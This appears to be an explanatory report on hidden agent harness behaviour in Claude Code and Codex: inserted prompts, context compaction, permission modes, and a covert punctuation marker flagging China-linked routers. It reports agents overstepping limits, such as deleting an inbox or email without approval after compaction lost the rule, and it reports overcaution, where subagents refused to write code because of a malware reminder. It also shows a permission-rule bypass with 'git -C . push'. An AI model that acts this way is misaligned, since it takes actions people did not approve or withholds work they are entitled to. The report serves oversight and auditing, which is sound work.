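# Hidden agent scaffolding and oversight by users and outside auditors

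## What a harness does and what it can hide

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so other software turns some of that output into actions, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, enforces permissions and decides when to stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that the term has no settled definition and proposes one that divides the harness into eight components.

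They also distinguish product harnesses, which do work for users, from evaluation harnesses, which give a model or agent test tasks and score the results. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known product harnesses, both mainly for programmers. Most public evidence about harnesses comes from coding agents, and it is still unclear how far it applies to other kinds of agent.

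A harness can shorten a conversation, add instructions to it or change what the agent may do, all without showing the user. Someone who sees the agent misbehave therefore cannot tell whether the model ignored an instruction or never received it. An outside tester has the same problem when interpreting a score.

### The agent loop

Anthropic illustrates the cycle in its developer documentation with a small programming job. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness sends the model that sentence, a list of available tools, any earlier conversation and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the user's messages. The model returns a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, and three fail. It adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, which returns a request to read two files. On the third call, the model requests an edit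 and a second test run, which passes. The fourth reply is a one-line report with no tool request, so the harness stops.

The model keeps no memory between these calls. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so every new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex puts up to four items ahead of the user's request: an explanation of the sandbox (the restricted area where commands run) and when to ask for approval, instructions from the user's settings file, further instructions gathered from several places, and a note of the current folder and command shell. OpenAI's server then adds a system message, whose content the software on the user's machine does not control.

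Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop in the notation of control theory. Let $s_t$ be the state of the run at step $t$, comprising its full context and any stored memory. The harness applies a function $c$ to that state, and the model receives only the result, $c(s_t)$. The model's action is then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

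where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its trained weights $\theta$, and the symbol $\sim$ means that the action is a random draw from a probability distribution. The harness carries out the action, collects an observation $o_t$ (the test output, say) and computes the next state, $s_{t+1}$, from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$.

The quantity $c(s_t)$ is the effective context, the exact input the model received at a given step after the harness added, removed or summarised material. If two runs with different histories reach the same effective context, the model's next action has the same probabilities in both. A sentence the user typed an hour ago can affect the next action only if it or some trace of it is still in $c(s_t)$. The user's screen is a separate function of the same state and need not match the effective context.

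Zhang and colleagues also argue that the choice of harness often changes test scores more than the choice of model does. Experiments would have to settle that, but the formula holds either way. The formula is a simplification, though, because it treats $c$ as the work of a single harness, while in Codex the user's machine assembles part of $c$ and OpenAI's server assembles the rest.

### Inserted text, rewritten context and changed permissions

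A harness can alter a run out of the user's sight in three main ways. One is to insert text that the user did not write, such as a system prompt or an injected reminder, which the harness adds to the conversation during the session. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a Claude Code session, lists 7,850 tokens of material ahead of the user's first message (a token is a word or a piece of one). The system prompt makes up 4,200 of them, and instruction files that the user or the user's team wrote make up 2,120. The message itself, a request to fix a login bug, takes 45. None of the earlier material appears in the terminal.

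The harness can also rewrite the context. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text one call can hold, and long jobs run into it. The harness then performs compaction, replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary takes up 12% as much space as the material it replaces. It keeps the user's requests, the important code, the errors and the pending tasks, and drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Codex used to produce a summary in ordinary text. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server now returns a compacted conversation that includes an encrypted item, which the user cannot read.

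Finally, permissions can change. The permission mode setting determines which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the harness blocks. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user before most file edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic has made auto mode the starting mode for most interactive sessions. It did this openly and described an earlier stage of the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users can still easily miss the change, because the terminal shows a notice only the first time a session starts in auto mode. After that, only the status bar names the mode.

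These changes can happen together. Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the switch affects what the model tries to do as well as what the harness allows. When a Codex user changes the approval setting mid-conversation, the harness adds a message about the change to the model's input. A Claude Code rule that forbids a whole tool removes that tool from the model's input.

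### Instructions and permissions

An instruction in the prompt is part of $c(s_t)$. It changes how likely the model is to take certain actions, but the model may still go against it. A permission rule takes effect after the model requests an action and before the harness carries it out. Anthropic tells users, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." If a rule blocks a request, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

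Claude Code users can write lasting instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration", though users can easily mistake them for enforced rules. It advises companies to use enforced settings to block particular tools, commands or files, and to use CLAUDE.md for code style, behavioural guidance and "data handling and compliance reminders". A company that follows this advice puts some of its compliance policy in instructions that the model can fail to follow.

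Enforcement also has gaps. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the model words a command. Many reasonable instructions also have no matching permission. For example, no simple software check can enforce "ask me if the requirements seem unclear".

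### An invented example

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent to move a web service to a new logging library and adds, "Do not edit settings.yaml." For forty steps that instruction is in the effective context, and the agent changes a dozen files but leaves settings.yaml alone. At step 41 the conversation approaches the model's context limit, and the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary records the goal, the finished files and the remaining work, which includes replacing a reference to the old library in settings.yaml, but it omits the prohibition. At step 42 the model requests an edit to settings.yaml. The permission mode allows file edits without approval, so the harness makes the change.

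The programmer's screen shows a clear order, a long stretch of work, a notice about compaction and then an edit to the one forbidden file. The edit was a sensible response to $c(s_{42})$, which contained no prohibition, but on the screen it looks like disobedience. The screen would look the same if the summary had kept the rule and the model had broken it. Only a record of the effective context at step 42 can distinguish these cases. The first requires a fix to the compaction step, and the second requires a fix to the model. A permission rule against editing settings.yaml would have stopped the edit in both cases. In Claude Code, moving the prohibition to the project's main CLAUDE.md file would also have helped, because the harness rereads that file after compaction.

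Something similar happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an agent called OpenClaw deleted Yue's inbox despite an instruction to ask first. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that Willison reproduced on his blog.

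Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted user message told it to continue, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't. The sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 random seeds, each run with five wordings of "continue". Repeating the rule after compaction lowered the count from 30 to 13. Losing the rule explains much of the behaviour, but this model sometimes deleted email without approval even when the rule was still in its context.

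*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. Across seven models, no agent broke a workplace rule while the full conversation was in view, but 30% of runs broke one after compaction. Chen then edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, and found that 60% of runs violated the rule when it was missing from the summary and none did when it was put back into the same summary. The 30% figure is a poor guide to everyday use because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, and results varied from no violations for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models.

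It also mattered where the rule appeared. In a smaller test on three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction, like the one in the invented example. The kind of rule mattered as well. Compaction had little effect on rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. It had a much larger effect on local rules, such as a spending limit, that the model could know only from its context.

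### Who sees what

How much of this a person can discover depends on their position. The table describes ordinary use of Claude Code and Codex, and other products may show more or less.

| Observer | Inserted text | Rewritten context | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Little of it. The system prompt stays off the screen, and some rules appear only as a one-line notice. Users can open their own instruction files. | A notice that compaction took place, without the summary | The current mode, and a list of rules on request |
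| Business deploying the agent | The instructions it writes, and a log of which instruction files loaded if it sets one up | A marker at the point of compaction, and the earlier transcript if it arranged to save one | The modes and rules it sets, and any checks it adds |
| Outside evaluator | Everything its own harness adds in its own tests, but usually nothing about the harness behind a published score | The same | The same |
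| Developer | The text it ships and the text its servers add | The compaction method, and the results where it keeps the data | The defaults and server-side switches, though not necessarily each customer's settings |

The business gets more information than the user only if it prepares in advance. Anthropic sells the loop inside Claude Code as a kit for building other agents. As an agent built with it runs, the kit sends the business messages showing each tool request, each result and when compaction occurs. The business can also attach a small program that saves the full transcript just before compaction. The stored record of a run, called a trace, may not contain the effective context, because a list of messages can leave out the system prompt and other text sent to the model with them.

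Zhang and colleagues object that scores are published with the name of the model but not the harness, although the two produced them together. They propose harness disclosure, which means publishing a description of the harness and its changes or giving one to authorised reviewers. For comparing models, one design they accept is a locked-harness comparison, in which every model runs in the same specified harness. An evaluator who builds that harness can know every word it sends to the model, but the test then covers a different system from the one customers use.

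Users and evaluators with technical skill can see more than the table suggests. Claude Code and Codex both let a user redirect model requests through another program, which can record them as they leave the machine. The recording will still miss anything the developer's server adds afterwards.

Even the developer may lack a full record. Some OpenAI customers choose zero data retention, which means the company does not store their data. Codex still has to carry the model's earlier reasoning from one call to the next, and it does so in encrypted form. Bolin notes that OpenAI keeps the decryption key for these customers but not the data. An investigator who wanted to read that reasoning later would need both the customer's copy and OpenAI's key.

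### Design, neglect and complexity

Some of this opacity is deliberate. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they "never see" the system prompt, and OpenAI chose to encrypt part of Codex's compacted conversation. Gertler and colleagues note that describing a harness exposes design choices a vendor may consider proprietary. Other details are left out because few users would want them. When Claude Code reads a 2,400-token file, for example, the terminal shows one line. A developer could choose to reveal what it has deliberately withheld, or a law or contract could require it to.

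In other cases, information is missing because nobody built a record of it, not because anyone decided to hide it. Gertler and colleagues drew up a sample specification for Claude Code from its public documentation. They marked three items as "not natively emitted": the configuration at the start of a run, a dedicated log of changes during the run, and the state at the end. An investigator could piece together part of the change log from file differences, session logs and permission events. Without such records, it is easy to blame the wrong component. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) show a session of the coding agent Qwen Code in which the harness updated itself without any action by the user. They report that programmers who notice worse results after such updates typically blame the model.

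A harness can be too complex for an observer to understand even when the developer has published the relevant facts. An investigator may need the launch command, several settings files, the software version, the subscription plan, the cloud provider and the model to work out which permission mode a Claude Code session started in. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off temporarily from its servers. The system prompt also varies between models. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models after staff read transcripts of their own sessions and found single requests with conflicting instructions, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another to add no comments.

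Anyone can read the code of an open-source harness, but to explain a particular run, an investigator also has to know which release was running and with which settings. Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied five open-source harnesses, including Codex, and found that they averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

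## Instructions and signals found by inspecting shipped software

Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source code, but the program runs on the user's own computer, so the user can inspect anything it adds to a prompt there. Programmers have recovered a lot of hidden text by searching the program file and recording the requests it sends. In March 2026, Anthropic also accidentally released the original source of one version. Nearly all of this work concerns Claude Code, so it is a poor guide to how often other harnesses add hidden text.

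### Searching the program and recording its requests

Anthropic ships Claude Code as minified JavaScript. Minifying shortens names and removes spacing, but most instructions for the model remain readable, so anyone can search them for a phrase. A search cannot establish whether the program sends that phrase in a given session, and the prompts have blanks that the program fills in as it runs. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, concluded that getting a complete system prompt required running Claude Code and capturing what it sent.

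Zechner, a programmer, had already written a tool for this called claude-trace. It modifies the function that Claude Code uses to contact Anthropic's servers so that it also saves every request and reply to a file. Claude Code keeps its own record of each conversation, but in 2025 that record left out the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all calls to Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Some Haiku calls were trivial, such as those that generated the whimsical messages shown while the user waits. Another was used to check whether a shell command concealed a second command, in which case the harness would prompt the user for approval. Someone reading only the local record would have missed this part of the permission system.

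Zechner's cchistory applies claude-trace to old releases. It removes the check that makes an outdated copy quit, sends the word "hello" and saves the resulting request, so that users can compare any two versions. One change between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67 is directly relevant to oversight. The earlier prompt included an instruction to explain any non-trivial shell command, "to make sure the user understands what you are doing", and the later prompt doesn't. Zechner guessed that Anthropic wanted fewer requests to its overloaded servers, but comparing the prompts can't confirm that motive or show whether the model explained its commands less often. Developers' own accounts, such as Anthropic's incident report of April 2026, are more informative about effects.

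Other programmers maintain similar archives. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* extracts the text of each release within minutes and logs changes across 216 versions. In June 2026 it listed 515 pieces of text, up from 350 before the maintainers widened their coverage. *Claude Code Changelog* (marckrenn, 2025) listed only 81 prompt files in late May 2026. The archives probably divide the text differently, and neither number measures how much of it reaches the model in one session. Piebald says its strings are exactly what Claude Code uses, which is true of the wording but not of the assembled prompt. Several entries describe substantial instructions but list zero tokens, perhaps because the program builds that text only when it runs.

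A third archive, SourcePulse's *phistory*, also covers Codex and another agent, Hermes. According to its own description, it runs each program once and intercepts the request before it reaches a real model. This takes few resources, but it misses the reminders that a harness adds later in a session.

### The source exposed in March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map inside, a debugging file that programmers use to trace an error in minified code back to the original line. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company included the file in a routine update by accident. As Xing explains in an account of the leak, a source map can hold the complete original code in one of its fields, so extracting it takes little skill. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) reports that the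 leaked code came to 512,000 lines in 1,906 files. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

The original code has meaningful names and a visible structure, which minified code lacks, so readers could see much more easily how Claude Code puts a prompt together. y-agent's *Prompt Assembly Pipeline* identifies one file with 403 prompt templates and another that inserts reminders into the conversation. Readers also found defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

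The source also contained features that customers never receive. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, by finisky, describes a mode for Anthropic employees who contribute to public software projects. It removes signs of AI involvement from their contributions, and its system prompt doesn't tell the model what it is. Anthropic's build process deletes the feature from the public version. Someone who read only the exposed source might therefore wrongly conclude that customers had this mode. The public program, read alone, doesn't show that Anthropic's staff use a different harness.

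### Server-side text and differences between users

None of these methods can detect text that a developer's server adds after a request arrives. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface and got the correct date back. The model couldn't have learned that date in training, so OpenAI's server had presumably supplied it. Willison then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and the date came back in French, so the custom prompt had not replaced the hidden one. A recording of either request on Willison's machine would have contained only Willison's own words.

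Companies that route Claude Code through their own server, known as a gateway, can also miss some of what the program sends. According to Anthropic's gateway documentation, a seemingly minor check for whether a faster mode is available goes directly to Anthropic and never appears in gateway logs.

An instruction missing from a captured prompt may still be reaching other users, because their settings may differ. minzique found that Claude Code reads about 200 environment variables, which are settings a program picks up from the operating system. Even twenty independent on-off settings would allow over a million combinations, and an archive that captures the prompt by sending one "hello" tests only one of them.

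### Injected reminders

Claude Code adds reminders to a conversation in response to particular events. These examples come from Piebald's list for version 2.1.186, released in June 2026.

| Event | What the reminder tells the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions another agent | The user wants to call that agent | 45 |
| A coordinating agent sends a message | The message is not input or approval from the user | 73 |
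| Auto mode is on | Make reasonable decisions without stopping for clarification, unless the task requires it | 124 |
| A background agent starts | Do not repeat its work or read its full transcript | 124 |
| Another Claude session sends a message | Treat it as a teammate's request, which cannot grant extra permissions | 162 |
| The user asks a side question | Answer without using tools | 244 |

Some of these instructions protect the user. For example, the reminder about coordinating agents includes an instruction not to believe an agent that claims the user has approved a deletion. An evaluator who saw the model refuse the deletion might credit the model's judgement, even though the harness had supplied a warning.

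A single reminder uses few tokens, but reminders stay in the conversation, so the total grows when the harness attaches one to a frequent event. A 100-token reminder on each of 200 file reads would add 20,000 tokens, unless compaction removed some of them.

A reminder can also make the agent fail. In a Hacker News thread headed *Regression*, a user of Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service for running agents, complained about a reminder to check for malware, which the harness attached to every file the model read. According to the user, the model would spend time and tokens on the check, decide that the file was harmless, then take the reminder to mean that it must not write any code, and quit. Anthropic charged for each of these sessions. The thread's full title refers to refusals by subagents, which are agents that a main agent starts to do part of a job. The user believed that Anthropic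 had addressed the problem once before.

This account comes from one user, who didn't report what share of sessions failed. But the mechanism is plausible, and rewording the reminder might have fixed the problem without changing the model.

Users have also complained about less harmful insertions. In 2025 Claude Code added background material to the user's first message, with a warning that it might not be relevant. In version 1.0.0, the warning included the line "Most of the time, it is not relevant." Zechner saw no point in adding text to the context and then telling the model to disregard it. By version 1.0.67 Anthropic had removed the quoted line but kept a shorter warning.

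### The instruction to work without asking

In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a week of frustration with Claude Code, which kept starting work that Milco had not approved. When Milco looked into the cause, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt. According to the paragraph, which begins "You are operating autonomously", nobody is following the session live, and the model can't expect a reply to any question before the task is finished. Under these instructions, the model should go ahead without asking if an action is reversible and follows from the original request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope that the user has to decide.

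Milco was in fact watching, with Manual mode on, and could have answered. The instruction did not switch off that mode's approval requests, but it discouraged the model from asking a different kind of question, such as which of two designs the user would prefer.

Milco searched the program file and found the paragraph in two places, but on a work account the agent denied having any such instruction. Milco suspected that Anthropic was withholding it from business customers or testing it on only some users.

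The evidence is stronger for the personal machine than for the work account. On the personal machine, the agent reproduced a paragraph that also exists in the program, so the paragraph was very probably in its context. On the work account, the only evidence is the agent's denial, and Willison has complained that such tools answer questions about themselves badly. Recording one request from each account would have settled the matter. The program clearly shipped with the text and inserts it under some conditions, but it is unclear which users received it.

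Milco responded by adding a rule to CLAUDE.md that quotes the hidden paragraph and cancels it. The model then receives contradictory instructions from Anthropic and the user and has to choose between them. A colleague who read only CLAUDE.md would at least learn about the conflict from the quoted text.

### Harnesses with public prompts

A Codex user with the same complaint could read the public code of Codex CLI, the version that runs in a terminal, instead of searching a program file. The code includes the goal prompts that the harness uses to keep the model working towards an objective, and its history records when their wording changed. The public code does not include the system message that OpenAI's server adds.

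Zechner went further and wrote a new harness, called pi. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Zechner complains that existing products make it hard to control the context "by injecting stuff behind your back that isn't even surfaced in the UI". The system prompt of pi is about 150 words long. The harness appends only the user's own instruction files, and the user can replace the whole prompt. Claude Code's prompt is many times longer, but Claude Code also has many more features to explain.

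Even in pi, a tool can return one version of a result for the model and another for the user's screen. Zechner added this because the two have different needs. A weather tool, for example, can send the model a sentence and give the interface a number to display. A difference between the screen and the effective context is therefore not evidence of concealment. In pi, anyone can see what the difference is by reading the code.

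Few users will inspect the software themselves. In *The irrational effectiveness of the Pi harness*, rednafi says they have "no idea" what Claude Code and Codex put into the system prompt, although Codex's prompts are public. Public code helps researchers and unusually determined users, but most people would need the information inside the product.

### The altered date

The find that drew the most attention involved the sentence in Claude Code's system prompt that gives the model the date. On 30 June 2026, a developer known as Thereallo (2026) described code that could hide a signal in that sentence by changing its punctuation, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

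The code first checks ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the setting that determines where Claude Code sends its requests. If the setting is empty or contains Anthropic's own address, the code leaves the sentence unchanged. Otherwise, it checks the hostname (the part of the address that names the server) against a list of domains and eleven keywords, including "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu". Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries in the domain list. They include large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and services whose names suggest that they provide unofficial access to Claude. The code uses the result to choose which apostrophe to put in the word "Today's".

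| Hostname | Character used as the apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) |
| On the domain list | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Contains a keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

If a custom address is set, the code also checks the computer's time zone. When the time zone is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the code replaces the hyphens in the date with slashes, so 2026-06-30 becomes 2026/06/30. The four possible apostrophe characters and two date formats allow eight combinations, or three bits of information.

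Schmalbach reproduced the logic with sample settings. A computer on Berlin time that used proxyai.com got a different apostrophe and a normal date. One on Shanghai time that used deepseek.cn got the modifier letter prime as its apostrophe and a date with slashes. The first entry on the domain list is "cn", so every address ending in .cn counted as a match.

Most users never sent a marker, because they used Anthropic's address. Thereallo's computer would have produced an ordinary sentence too. But custom addresses also have legitimate uses. Companies set them to use their own gateways, and researchers set them to record requests. A company on Shanghai time with an internal gateway would have had slashes in its dates, even if the gateway matched neither list.

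The two lists were lightly scrambled, so searching the program for "baidu" would not find them. Recording requests usually would not have revealed the marker either, because requests sent to the default address contain a normal date. To find it, someone had to read the code, or happen to use a custom address and compare the characters one by one.

#### When it began

Reports differ on when the marker was introduced. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called it "an experiment we launched in March". The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) dates it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) suggests the marker may have been a response to a US government decision on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models.

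Schmalbach's comparison of adjacent releases is the best evidence of when the marker shipped. Version 2.1.90 contains a plain date sentence, and version 2.1.91 contains the check. The marker therefore reached the public on 2 April, and a decision in June cannot explain it. Shihipar may have been counting from internal work or testing in March, which would be consistent with that release date. The March exposure did not reveal the marker because the exposed source was an earlier version, 2.1.88.

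#### Discovery, explanation and removal

The Decoder credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with first finding the marker. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) mentions a separate GitHub report that confirmed the mechanism and covered versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Thereallo and Schmalbach each published the logic in enough detail for others to repeat the check. Shihipar also confirmed that the code exists.

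Shihipar said on X that the marker was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but many developers there get access in other ways. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Shihipar's explanation fits the code, whose keyword list begins with the names of those three companies.

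Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reported on 6 July that Anthropic had removed it. By then Alibaba had banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks". Malwarebytes noted on 7 July that Anthropic had still not published a detailed post-mortem.

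The marker sorted requests into a few categories and did not identify individual machines. "Backdoor" is the wrong word for what the code did, because, as Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out, nothing in it allowed remote control, collected files or stole passwords. Schmalbach preferred "covert route fingerprinting" to "spyware".

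It is also unclear what Anthropic did with the marker. A marked request goes first to the custom address, and the marker reaches Anthropic only if the server there forwards the request with its punctuation intact. Schmalbach recorded no live traffic. Penligent adds that inspecting the program can't establish whether Anthropic's servers read the marker, stored it or acted on it. Shihipar's statement suggests that Anthropic intended to use the marker, but he did not say how many accounts it caught.

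### Reasons for not showing inserted text

Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had reason to look for resellers but objected to the method. Claude Code could have sent the same information in a labelled field, with documentation and a line in the release notes. The notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check. Thereallo argued that hiding a signal in the prompt of a tool that can read files and run commands "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe".

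A labelled field would have worked for honest customers, but probably not for catching resellers, who could delete or falsify it on their own servers. The hidden marker could work only while resellers didn't know about it. Thereallo replied that a serious adversary could defeat the marker by changing the hostname or time zone, or by altering the program. That is true, but the marker may still have been useful, because it went without public notice for almost three months and some resellers may have forwarded it in that time.

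As a compromise, Schmalbach suggested telling users that prompts may include routing information, but not publishing the lists. Anthropic would have lost some of the benefit because resellers would have known to look for a marker, but a company with a gateway could have asked what the program was adding to its prompts. Penligent similarly argues that users generally expect an online service to keep its fraud detection private, but don't expect a program on their own computer to disguise what it sends. Preventing abuse is a reasonable argument for keeping the detection rules secret, but a weaker one for concealing from paying customers that the program marks their prompts at all.

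Competition is another reason for secrecy. Axios reported that the March exposure gave Anthropic's competitors a detailed plan of unreleased features. Competitors also copy prompts. According to Zechner, the open-source harness opencode uses a shortened copy of an early Claude Code prompt when it runs Claude models. But leaving a shipped prompt out of the interface does little to keep it from competitors, who can read it in Piebald's archive minutes after each release. It mostly keeps the text from users who don't know where to look. Competition is a stronger reason to withhold unreleased features and text that never leaves the developer's servers.

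Developers could also reasonably object that showing every insertion would clutter the screen. A programmer fixing a bug does not want to read a note about background agents each time one starts. A harness could keep reminders off the main screen and let the user open the full text of any request. Users could then still inspect every part of an interaction, as Zechner demanded.

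## Rewritten context and changed settings in developers' own accounts

Inspecting a shipped program can uncover a hidden instruction, but it rarely shows how that instruction affected anyone's work. Developers are better placed to find out, because they have the history of every change, their own test results and reports from users. Anthropic and OpenAI have published investigations into complaints about their coding agents, as well as documentation on how their products shorten conversations, change permissions and switch between models.

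### How compaction works

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account written with OpenAI's Codex team, describes the simple form of compaction that Codex used in 2025. When the context window was nearly full, the harness prompted the model to summarise the conversation, cleared the context and started again with the summary as the first message.

Claude Code's method has more stages, which y-agent's *Context Compaction* describes from a reading of the program's source code. The harness estimates the token count by dividing the number of characters by four. When the count gets too high, it first replaces the oldest messages with a marker, without summarising them. At 90% of the context window, it begins to summarise older stretches of work one at a time. When only about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain, it starts a second copy of the agent, running the same model, to summarise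 everything except the last four messages.

The copy first writes notes on the conversation, and the harness discards those notes. The copy then writes a summary under nine headings, including one for all the user's messages. In y-agent's example, the conversation shrinks from about 185,000 tokens to 30,000. If Anthropic's server still rejects a request as too long, the harness compacts the conversation once more and retries. y-agent studied the code, not live sessions, so some of these stages may have been inactive for customers, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

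y-agent also found a mismatch that has nothing to do with summaries. When a command produces a very long output, the user's screen gets all of it and the model gets a compressed version. A user could therefore read a warning in a test log and reasonably assume that the model had read it too.

Codex now relies on OpenAI's server for compaction and receives the encrypted item that Bolin described. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the server compacts a conversation when it crosses a threshold the developer sets, such as 200,000 tokens, and the developer's software includes the item in later requests. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

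Claude Code also doesn't show its summary on screen, but it sends the summary as plain text in the next request, so a tool such as claude-trace would record it. A recorded Codex request would contain only the encrypted item and whatever else the server had left in place.

The two methods also treat the user's instructions differently. Claude Code asks a model to include all the user's messages in the summary, and the model may leave one out. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the server keeps every user message word for word and replaces the model's answers, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. This would have preserved the order not to edit settings.yaml in the invented example.

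OpenAI is less definite in its current guide, saying only that the compacted conversation can include some earlier items. For automatic compaction, it tells developers that they can drop everything before the encrypted item. An early instruction might then survive only in encrypted form, and neither the user nor the developer could check that it was there.

The encrypted item can contain part of the tool list. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's description in the item. Manual compaction does not, so the model loses the tool unless the developer supplies it again.

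Tibo reports that Codex performed worse in OpenAI's tests as the number of compactions in a session increased, but gives no figures. More sessions were also using compaction over time. OpenAI changed the harness to avoid summarising earlier summaries and added a warning that long conversations and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

### Anthropic's report of April 2026

On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published the results of an investigation in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected Cowork (its agent for office work) and its kit for building other agents. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

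| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

#### The lower reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that affects how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

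Anthropic explained the reason for this change in a dialog inside Claude Code. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, pointed to this notice when users complained, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the public changelog had also included the change. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many users still felt the company had not drawn enough attention to it. Some customers who used Cowork or the desktop app on a Pro plan could not change the setting.

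Anthropic then added notices at startup and a more visible control, but most users stayed on medium effort, so telling them about the new default evidently wasn't enough to get most of them to reconsider it. Anthropic eventually restored high effort as the default and set an even higher level for Opus 4.7.

#### The discarded reasoning

The bug of 26 March came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of each recent prompt, called a cache, which makes the next call faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity, the copy has expired and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once at that point to shorten the prompt.

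In practice, once a session had been idle for an hour, the harness told the server on every later request to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The shortened prompts also no longer matched the cached copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

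The bug would have been hard to diagnose from a recording. Claude Code's command to discard reasoning was in a header, a line of settings sent with the request, so the recorded request may have contained reasoning that the server removed before the model received it. An investigator would have had to notice the header and know what it did.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a "corner case", were normal for some users. In a blog post, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions left open for long periods and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

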